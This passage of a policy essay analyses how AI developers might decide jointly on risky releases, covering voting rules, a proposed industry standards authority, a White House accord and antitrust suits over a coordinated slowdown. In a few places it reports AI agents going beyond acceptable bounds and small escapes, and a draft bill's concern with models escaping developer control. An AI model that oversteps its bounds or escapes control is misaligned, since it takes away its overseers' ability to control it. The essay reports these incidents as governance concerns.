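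A developer could ask for computer chips, early access to the model or an end to a lawsuit instead of cash. Such deals can make the group less safe, because a developer with an alarming test result might accept one and keep quiet about the result. Banning side deals would help, as would requiring every member to put its reasons in writing.

A supermajority rule weakens holdouts without any ban. If the proposer needs four votes including its own, it has to persuade only three of the other four and can leave out whichever demands the most for its vote. Each then has a reason to demand less than the others, which pushes their demands towards zero.

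Rivals may also vote no just to delay a competitor. In the United Nations Security Council, where five countries hold vetoes, such motives are hard to separate from sincere objections. Bostrom and colleagues note that members often defend a veto as serving the common good. In 2011, for example, the United States blocked a resolution on Israeli settlements and said the text would impede peace talks. A developer could likewise block a rival's release and cite safety. In the US, it might then face a claim that the veto was an illegal boycott.

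If one rival always votes no, the group holds back a beneficial step 12% of the time under a simple majority, up from 3%. With four of the five votes required, the figure rises from 18% to 50%, and under unanimity the step never happens. The proposer may be just as biased in its own favour. If it always votes yes, a harmful step passes 12% of the time under a simple majority and 1.4% of the time when four votes are required.

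Bostrom and colleagues point out that the choice of voters can also bias a decision. If only those able to take a step may vote on it, the vote excludes people who never developed the ability because they thought the step was a bad idea. A vote among frontier developers would clearly have this bias, since people who think frontier AI is too dangerous to build are unlikely to own a frontier lab. By contrast, the NSABB included specialists in public health, national security and law enforcement as well as biologists, and most members presumably had no flu research of their own to publish.

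### Ties and defaults

A simple remedy for the proposer's bias is to bar the proposer from voting on its own step, but the four remaining voters can tie. In the model, they do so about 11% of the time, whether the step is harmful or beneficial. If a tie means that the step goes ahead, harmful steps pass 12% of the time and the group needlessly holds beneficial ones 1.4% of the time. If a tie means waiting, harmful steps pass 1.4% of the time and the group needlessly holds beneficial ones 12% of the time.

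A tied vote supports both sides equally, so the choice should depend on which mistake is worse. For an irreversible step, that favours waiting. But the wording of the question can reverse this default. If a pause lasts until a majority votes to lift it, a tie continues the pause. If it lasts three months unless a majority extends it, a tie ends it, and the developers who want to resume need only two votes. The members should choose between these rules when they write the agreement, before any of them knows which side it will be on.

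A third result, like the mistrial in Coughlan's argument, would suit a tie better than either default. The step could wait 90 days while an outside tester examined the disputed point, and the members would then vote again. A second tie would leave the hold in place. The H5N1 papers followed a similar path, although the board never tied. After its first recommendation, the authors had time to clarify their data, and the members then reviewed the evidence again.

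### The case for acting alone

Voting has a drawback that is hard to put into the table, because people who defy their group are sometimes right about things that nobody else will see for decades. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it isn't clear whether following their principle of conformity would have done good overall in the past. In their 2013 working paper, they wrote that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. They called such implications embarrassing for their argument.

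The working paper suggests luck as another explanation for centuries of progress, besides the reply that the curse offset the excessive caution of deferential ages. Luck is a plausible explanation because the gambles may have been connected. Everyone who defied authority in the name of science may have been making a single bet on science and innovation, which could have won by chance. If it was luck, groups deciding now should adopt the principle. If the curse was offsetting a bias towards conformity that still exists, removing the curse could make things worse.

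*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, argues that the bias still exists. Groups punish dissenters or deny them money and promotion, and finding a better way of doing anything is already hard without that pressure. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of incoming missiles to be false. The post concludes that people who want caution should point to specific harms instead of distrusting lone action in general. It adds that in fields like weapons technology, the dangers are widely understood and altruists acting alone are a minor factor.

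This seems right for most of life, but its examples don't apply well to irreversible AI steps. Petrov declined to raise the alarm, and a developer bound by a vote could still hold back. Hospitals could have abandoned handwashing if it had failed. Tubman was fighting people who didn't share her aims, whereas the curse concerns people who want the same thing but estimate its value differently. A commenter on the post makes the same point about Galileo and the Church.

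The closest historical parallels are cases where someone released dangerous knowledge, and there the record is less clear. In the late 1970s the magazine *The Progressive* figured out and published how a hydrogen bomb works, which only four governments are thought to have known. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat feared that the Germans were building an atomic bomb, so he told colleagues that uranium might make one, which set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether either decision was a mistake.

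The arithmetic also partly supports the defenders of lone action. If a harmful go-ahead and a needless hold are equally bad, letting any one developer act does better than requiring a simple majority when fewer than about one proposal in 19 is harmful. For doubtful but less dangerous steps, a group might require just one other developer to agree. In the model, this cuts harmful go-aheads from 58% under lone action to 18%, and raises needless holds only from 0.01% to 0.3%. The group could then require four votes of five only for the few steps that nobody can take back, such as publishing the weights of a highly capable model.

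Votes are also most useful when members disagree freely beforehand, since a group whose members all defer to one another has fewer independent opinions. The working paper's slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". Developers could protect the independence of members' opinions by having them write down their estimates before they meet, and by publishing dissents as the NSABB did. The six members who lost the vote on Fouchier's paper left a record of their reasons, which anyone deciding on a similar paper could read.

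## An industry standards authority modelled on FINRA

Developers who want to make decisions jointly need an organisation that can hold its members to the outcome. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for US brokers. The three companies already share information through the Frontier Model Forum, and the new body would also set standards for them.

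### What the companies have confirmed

The idea came from Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who in July proposed a body under federal oversight in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The industry would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. Any company whose model exceeded certain benchmark scores would count as a frontier lab, while smaller developers would be exempt. Labs would at first submit models voluntarily for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the US. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown.

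For a while the government seemed likely to take part. Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, developed with the Treasury secretary's involvement, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* recounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, would also have overseen the new body.

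By late September that plan had stalled because a draft executive order hadn't won enough support inside the administration. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to The Information, a technology news site. The three companies now hoped to launch a body without government oversight, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

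OpenAI has publicly confirmed the joint work and that it grew out of Hassabis's proposal. The authority's name, timetable, functions and lack of government oversight have been described only by unnamed sources. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that the working group was still discussing whether the authority would test models itself. It also reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June, about becoming chief executive.

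The reports don't describe any enforcement powers. Hassabis's essay is still the best public source on the funding. As of the start of December, the companies don't appear to have announced a launch, a chief executive or a charter. Meta and xAI weren't among the three companies in the talks. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

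### How FINRA gets brokers to obey

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) notes. It writes rules for brokers, licenses them, examines their books, and can fine, suspend or expel them. These powers work because federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong, so an expelled firm has to close that business.

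The SEC approves FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties and can punish brokers itself. In 2024 a federal appeals court, in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought it was probably unconstitutional for a private body to put a firm out of business without prior government review.

An AI authority without a statute could copy some of this by contract.

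| FINRA's power | Could an AI authority have it without a statute? |
|---|---|
| Compulsory membership | No. A developer can decline to join, or leave |
| Examinations | Yes, if members agree to open their systems |
| Fines | Yes, up to the amount a member would rather pay than leave |
| Expulsion | Yes, but the expelled developer can go on releasing models |
| A public regulator to review its decisions | Probably not with any legal force |

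On the last row, Fortune (2026) describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. This slightly overstates the SEC's uniqueness, because the Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises a similar body for futures brokers. In both cases, Congress passed a law for that industry, but it has passed no such law for AI.

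Expulsion would also work badly in such a small group. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and can expel one without much harm to its purpose. If an authority with three members expelled one of them for a reckless release, it would lose control over the developer it most needed to restrain.

Considerable misconduct persists even with FINRA's full powers. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that about 7% of US financial advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of them lost their jobs afterwards, and 44% of those who did found another job in the industry within a year.

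An authority funded by industry might favor the companies it oversees. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares it with credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA addresses this problem with a board on which public members outnumber industry members, though critics worry that the public members' own interests shift over time. The article recommends that only neutral sources fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested", and that industry money go to shared testing equipment. This seems sensible, since a developer gains much more from a lenient definition than from cheap equipment. ARI, an advocacy group, wants government to set the standards, and argues that developers have backslid on their own safety commitments over the past year.

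### The nuclear industry's inspectors

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) may be a better guide, because no law requires anyone to join it. American utilities founded it in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and its operators had also misread what was happening. The lesson never reached the staff at Three Mile Island. INPO collects reports of such events and sends the lessons to every plant.

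INPO also inspects plants. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies' plants spends a couple of weeks watching how a plant runs, and INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It shares the ratings with the chief executives of the other utilities but not with the public. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994), the best-known study of INPO, describes how much the executives disliked getting a poor rating in front of their peers.

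Reactor owners face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. Federal rules require them to carry property insurance, which they buy mainly from a mutual insurer they own. The insurer requires INPO membership and charges less for plants with good ratings. Membership is therefore nearly compulsory, although no statute requires it. A separate federal law makes every reactor owner help pay if an accident at one plant costs the public more than that plant's own insurance covers, so each owner has a direct financial interest in how the others run their reactors.

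INPO can't shut a reactor. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the managers to change. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut in March 1987, after learning that operators had been asleep on duty. INPO then pressed the company's board, and senior executives left. Its criticism carried far more weight once the public regulator had acted.

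Reactors did become more reliable. In 1980 a typical American reactor had several unplanned automatic shutdowns a year and ran at less than 60% of capacity. By the early 2000s it had less than one such shutdown a year and ran at around 90%. Rees gives INPO much of the credit. It's difficult to say how much it deserves, because every nuclear utility joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. The regulator also tightened its rules in those years, and owners had a financial reason to improve, since a reactor earns nothing while it is shut. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety didn't get worse after utilities sold plants to companies that ran them for profit, and by some measures improved.

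In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The hole had taken years to form, and neither INPO nor the regulator had caught it.

Some chemical companies stayed out of the industry's safety programme, Responsible Care, so members can be compared with non-members, which isn't possible in nuclear power. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members cut their pollution more slowly than non-members did. The programme had no real penalties then, and companies could benefit from its reputation without doing what it required. An AI authority without sanctions could easily have the same problem.

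AI developers compete for the same customers, whereas nuclear utilities in the 1980s mostly sold power in separate territories and so lost nothing by showing a neighbour how they worked. Inspectors who made plants safer also often made them more profitable, because an unsafe reactor tends to be an unreliable one, but a developer that holds back a model usually just loses sales.

Of INPO's practices, sharing near misses would transfer most easily. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents went beyond acceptable bounds. If the authority could collect these incidents in one format, a developer might learn from a rival's small escape before having a large one itself.

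### Stopping a release, and keeping members in

As reported, the authority would set standards and perhaps run tests. It could tell a member that its model had failed and publish the result, but the member could still release the model.

The members could go further and promise by contract not to release a model that fails, but a member can escape any ruling by resigning. Suppose membership is worth $300 million to a developer, through cheaper insurance and customers who insist on certified models, and the authority tells it to hold a release worth $500 million. The developer would be better off leaving, and a larger fine wouldn't change that, because leaving avoids the fine too. A voluntary body can enforce only rules that cost a member less than membership is worth, and holding back a flagship model is about the most expensive thing a rule could require.

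Several measures could discourage developers from leaving. Each member could agree to stay bound for six months after giving notice, so that it couldn't resign to avoid a 90-day wait ordered by the authority. Courts would have to enforce this promise between competitors, which antitrust law may prevent. Insurers could demand membership, as they do in nuclear power, though AI developers have no comparable duty to insure. Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, as Tam notes. If the state accepted only auditors whom the authority had certified, developers covered by the law would have to deal with the authority.

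Expelling a member also can't undo an irreversible step. The authority would need the power to block such steps in advance, which Hassabis's essay proposes only for the later, compulsory stage.

Developers outside the authority further limit how much it can reduce risk. In the running five-developer example, even if the authority kept all three of its members from ever taking a harmful step, the chance that at least one of the other two did so would still be 29%, half the original 58%.

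### The White House accord

All five American frontier developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", on 29 September. Trump signed it alongside executives from Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The one-page accord is voluntary, and Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

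Each company promised four layers of control. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check it again. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which overlaps with the standards authority's proposed role.

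The first layer covers training as well as release, so in principle it reaches steps such as wide internal use, which a review before release would miss. The checking is weaker because, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, so six companies could each use a different auditor and method. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditors assess whether a company's controls "are operating as intended". The company itself decides what the controls are intended to do. If it has accepted a 5% chance of disaster, an auditor can confirm that its monitors run properly and still have no reason to object to that risk.

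Nobody in government has the job of checking either. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, which will coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Crowell & Moring's list of the force's tasks doesn't include inspecting the companies.

The signatories acknowledged that it might later make sense to turn the four layers into law. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. After the November elections the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. Unless Trump changes his mind, the companies can therefore expect to avoid a strong statute for the next two years. This gives them less reason to build a strict authority than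 the utilities had under the nuclear regulator. Wiblin sees better prospects for narrower measures, including a duty to report incidents to Congress. This duty would also cover Meta and xAI, and if Congress passed the reports on, the authority could learn from accidents at companies that had never joined it.

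## Antitrust law: the subscribers' lawsuit over the slowdown

When competing developers vote on releases, pause together or set up a standards authority, they are making an agreement of a kind that American courts treat with suspicion under antitrust law. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (another name for xAI) in federal court in Northern California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down.

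### The alleged agreement

Users in Florida and California filed the lawsuit, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They subscribe to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent everyone in the country who pays for one of these services. They allege that most of the coordination happened in public on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis replied in agreement. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that the law doesn't let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They claim financial harm because a subscription is worth less if the models behind it improve more slowly than they would have under competition.

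The subscribers think the coordination began in July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They point to a joint statement by the labs' employees that month, which acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. But the statement asked the government for help, so it is weak evidence of a private deal.

The subscribers object to a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own accountability with collective restraint. They don't object to a company that slows down by its own choice, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws': Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google face lawsuit*. They also accept companies asking the government for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*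 (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private deals between the most powerful companies control its safety. He seems about as worried as Amodei, and disagrees with him mainly about who should be in charge.

SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and to invoke arbitration, a private process outside the courts. The subscribers opposed this on 27 October (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By mid-November the judge had refused the separation (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet on whether the companies agreed to anything.

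### Proving an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade", so no one acting alone can violate it. A developer that decides on its own to hold back a model has made no agreement, even if it hopes its rivals will do the same. The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic each chose in 2026 therefore carry little risk under Section 1.

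An agreement doesn't have to be secret or in writing. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, listing all eight as recipients. He asked them to require cheaper cinemas to charge a minimum price for films that had already played in his own. The distributors largely did so. Nobody proved that they had talked to one another, but the Supreme Court held it was enough that each knew the manager was inviting joint action and then took part.

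Amodei's essay was also an open invitation to rivals. But the distributors changed their terms, while no AI company has visibly slowed down because the others promised to.

Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough. Public statements can be among those facts. Airline passengers who accused four large American carriers of agreeing to limit the number of seats relied partly on what executives had told investors about "discipline". A judge let that case proceed in 2016, and in 2023 she refused to end it before trial for the two airlines that hadn't settled. The AI executives spoke more explicitly about slowing down than the airline executives did, but the passengers could also point to how many seats the airlines had actually offered.

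One of Altman's remarks may help the subscribers. He said OpenAI didn't need an antitrust exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). A court could interpret the remark as joining Amodei's plan or as promising to let in outside evaluators, which each company can do by itself.

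For now, the companies can answer that they have not acted together. They would lose that defence if they agreed to an effective pause. As Felstead points out, the commitments, notifications, checks and penalties that make a pause work would also prove that competitors had agreed to it.

### Two ways of judging an agreement

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its competitive benefits. The plaintiffs must first show that the agreement harmed competition in some market. The companies can then point to a competitive benefit, such as a better product, and the plaintiffs can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved it too.

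Courts usually treat a few types of agreement, including price-fixing and limits on output, as illegal per se, which means they condemn the agreement without weighing its reasons or effects. If a court treated a pause this way, the companies' evidence about the dangers of AI wouldn't matter.

A pause resembles a limit on output, because developers agree not to make or sell something. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football, the Supreme Court wrote that output limits are ordinarily illegal per se, but it applied the rule of reason because college teams can't offer a football season without agreeing on some things. AI developers would struggle to make the same argument, since each can build a model without the others.

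The penalties are large enough to worry a company's lawyers even when they expect to win. Private plaintiffs who succeed collect three times their loss, and each defendant is liable for the whole sum. Suppose 50 million people each pay $20 a month and a six-month slowdown makes their subscriptions worth 10% less. They would lose $600 million in total, so the defendants would owe $1.8 billion, and the subscribers could collect all of it from any one defendant. State attorneys general can also sue, even if the federal government decides not to. In the worst cases, federal prosecutors can bring criminal charges, which carry up to ten years in prison for executives.

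To win damages, the four subscribers would still have to prove that a slowdown happened, that an agreement caused it, and that it made their subscriptions worth less. It's hard to know what models they would otherwise have had, and Anthropic was still releasing new ones in November.

### Safety as a defence

The main obstacle for a safety agreement is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a potential client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court didn't try to determine whether this was true. It held that the rule of reason considers only effects on competition, and that the society's defence was "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court added that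 many products are dangerous if badly made, and that judges can't protect the public by giving the makers monopoly privileges.

The lawyers in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) had a more sympathetic cause. They represented poor defendants in Washington for low fees, and about 100 of them stopped taking new cases until the city paid more. The Supreme Court held this illegal per se. A court might well rule the same way if developers jointly stopped releasing models until Congress passed a safety law.

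Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people who never bought anything from them. The second reason distinguishes the developers less than it seems to, since a badly built bridge can also kill people who never hired an engineer. I would put more weight on the scope of the rule, because the engineers' ban covered every project, however safe, whereas developers could agree to stop only models that fail a specified test.

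*United States v. Brown University* (1993) also gives the developers some support. The government had accused Ivy League universities and MIT of agreeing on how much financial aid to offer students. A federal appeals court sent MIT's case back to the trial judge because he hadn't properly considered the argument that the agreement opened the universities to poorer students. But that court's decisions don't bind courts in California, and the argument was partly about competition, since more students could then choose among the universities.

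Enforcers have reason to be wary when an industry says it is cooperating for the public's benefit. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American car makers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay those controls for years. The companies settled without admitting the charge. AI developers with a common safety standard might likewise be tempted to do no more than the standard requires.

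### Boycotts and captured standards

A group boycott is an agreement among competitors to refuse to deal with another firm or to keep it out of the market. Industry bodies that approve products can easily end up taking part in one. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the American Gas Association tested gas burners and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. It refused the seal to Radiant's burner, and gas companies in the association wouldn't supply gas for use in unapproved burners. Radiant said the tests weren't objective and that its competitors influenced them. The Supreme Court let the claim go ahead and treated the refusal to supply gas as illegal per se.

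An AI standards authority could be in the same position if cloud companies agreed to host only the models it approved. Google, for example, develops frontier models and also rents computing power to other AI companies.

The Court has since become more lenient. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers had expelled a member without a hearing or an explanation. The Court held that the expulsion wasn't illegal per se unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something that firms needed to compete. Certification by an AI authority might meet the second condition if insurers and large customers came to demand it.

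*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) shows how a competitor can capture an open process. A private fire-safety association writes an electrical code that many American governments adopt as law. Indian Head wanted the code to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Without breaking the association's rules, steel-pipe makers recruited 230 people to join and attend its annual meeting, where the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The largest steel-pipe maker argued that it was trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law permits, but the Supreme Court rejected this defence and upheld the verdict against it. The Court was more favourable to associations that rely on expert judgment and keep members with a financial interest from biasing the result.

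The critics who saw a possible antitrust violation in Project Glasswing could argue that it was a boycott of the excluded security firms. That claim looks fairly weak if Anthropic alone chose the members, because a company can generally choose its own customers. It would be stronger if members had helped decide which of their rivals to exclude. The excluded firms would probably also have to show that they couldn't compete without Mythos Preview, which became harder after GPT-5.5 roughly matched it.

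### How risky each remedy is

No court has ruled on any of these arrangements for AI, so the grades below are a judgment based on the older cases.

| Remedy | Antitrust risk | Main way to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging safety test results | Low | Leave out prices, release dates and product plans |
| A shared outside tester | Low | Each developer still makes its own decision |
| Pooled risk estimates that bind nobody | Low to moderate | An outsider collects the estimates and publishes only the result |
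| Common safety standards | Moderate | Open meetings, appeals, and votes for people who aren't competitors |
| A shared auditor who triggers pauses | Moderate to high | Each developer stops only for its own model's failures |
| An express agreement to pause | High | A law or formal government protection |
| A veto over a rival's release | Very high | Give the decision to a public authority |

Antitrust risk is lowest when an arrangement improves the information developers use and highest when it changes who decides. In the five-developer example, sharing evidence cut the chance of a harmful step from 58% to 11% and would carry little legal risk. Cutting it further, to 3.1% with a majority vote or 1.3% with the average estimate, would require the developers to give up the right to decide for themselves.

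Even exchanging test results can create legal risk. A developer that describes an unreleased model's abilities in detail also reveals its plans, and rivals who learn they aren't about to fall behind might relax. A subscriber could then argue that the safety talks helped the companies slow down together. An outside tester can prevent most of this by telling each developer only about the dangers it needs to check for.

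If developers used the coordinated pausing scheme's shared auditor, rivals would not have to sign an agreement with each other. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a direct agreement, but notes that one developer's failed test would still stop another developer's product. In *Interstate Circuit*, the film distributors lost even though they had dealt separately with the cinema chain.

Developers could avoid most of this risk by each promising to stop only when its own model fails, but they would lose most of the benefit. In the earlier example, a shared trigger stopped all five dangerous models 97% of the time, while separate promises would stop all five only 3% of the time. A developer could recover some of the benefit by publishing the failed test, so that its rivals could run it on their own models and decide separately what to do.

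A veto has both of the main antitrust problems, because it limits output and lets competitors keep a particular company out of the market. A supermajority rule would make it harder for one hostile rival to block a release, but four companies voting against the fifth may look even more like a boycott.

### Ways through existing law

In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law doesn't stop competitors from jointly asking the government for laws, even laws that would hurt their rivals. Developers could therefore ask Congress together for a compulsory pause, but they couldn't start the pause themselves to make their case.

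Congress has also made it easier for competitors to do research together. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government owe actual rather than triple damages if they lose. This protection would suit a shared project on better safety tests. But it generally doesn't extend to agreements that restrict members' separate research or sales of their own products, so a pause would fall outside it. Holland & Knight calls the protection partial for AI pacing. The firm also advises that a court will treat companies that invest jointly in safety research and set their own timelines very differently from companies that agree to slow down.

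A 2004 amendment gives similar protection to organisations that write standards if their process is open, balances different interests and allows appeals. The protection doesn't cover the companies taking part. An authority run by three leading developers might have trouble meeting the balance requirement unless it gave real power to outsiders.

The nearest precedent for sharing warnings is a 2014 statement on cybersecurity by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal antitrust enforcers. The agencies said companies could exchange technical details of threats, such as malware signatures, without much antitrust concern. A legal analysis on Mondaq describes the statement as a useful model for sharing information about AI flaws and incidents, but one that doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate their pace, capabilities or release dates. The agencies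 can't protect companies from private lawsuits, though judges may find the agencies' views persuasive.

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether the department currently intends to sue over a particular plan. The department relaunched the programme on 8 July 2026. Four weeks later it withdrew a letter it had given in 1987 to Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote their shares. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) treats the two events together as evidence of how much such letters are worth. The 1987 letter lasted 39 years, so these letters have some value, but developers would be relying on one for a plan that a future administration might dislike.

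An older law, the Defense Production Act, also comes close to what Amodei has asked for. It lets the government invite competitors to make a voluntary agreement for national defence, and gives those who follow the agreement a defence against antitrust suits. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work, and officials must monitor the meetings. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. An administration that believed a pause was necessary could try it for AI, but the current one seems unlikely to because Trump has rejected a slowdown.

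The surest way to avoid antitrust liability is a law that orders developers to stop, because a company that obeys the law isn't conspiring with anyone. Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill that would allow such orders in limited cases. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

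State laws need more care if they leave the decision to people in the industry. North Carolina's dental board, made up mostly of practising dentists, told people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the board had no immunity from antitrust law because no state official actively supervised it. A state board of AI developers would also lack immunity without that supervision.

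A judge could also order a pause. On 12 November four non-profits, including Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop the five American frontier developers from developing or releasing new models until safety measures catch up, according to HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*. They are suing under California's unfair competition law. Four of the five developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, are also being sued by subscribers for agreeing to slow down.

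### The argument over an exemption

Amodei has asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and says officials wouldn't need to take part in them. Such a waiver wouldn't protect an agreement that came out of the conversations. AI companies seem to have wanted more in private. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that they had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

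The argument for acting is that legal uncertainty stops even harmless cooperation. Company lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts at other labs about security problems because the law is unclear, according to Just Security, and start-ups have less money for legal advice. Felstead wants antitrust enforcers to explain when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason. The enforcers withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened a public inquiry on the subject. Felstead doesn't want a general exemption, and thinks any mechanism for safety agreements needs conditions that stop it from covering ordinary collusion.

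Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, criticized the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, meaning that established companies would be protecting themselves from newcomers. PYMNTS reported that some smaller technology companies share this worry. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, argued that existing laws already cover dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products and that the law already allows legitimate work on safety. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

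Kanter's argument works for sharing tests and warnings, but it doesn't address the reason for a joint decision. A careful developer can make its own model safe and still suffer when a more optimistic developer releases something dangerous. That supports giving someone authority over all the developers, but it doesn't show that the developers themselves should have it. Ferguson's worry about newcomers is a good reason to prefer a public body, if one exists in time.

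Stanley Woodward, who now heads the antitrust division, invited any frontier lab with a concern to come to a meeting, and mentioned the 2014 cybersecurity statement. Most of the unnamed antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption from Congress but thought guidance would be useful. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that even guidance shouldn't invite officials to weigh safety benefits against lost competition, because *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids this and enforcers have no expertise in it. That expert still preferred guidance to a statute, because officials can change guidance more easily as the technology changes.

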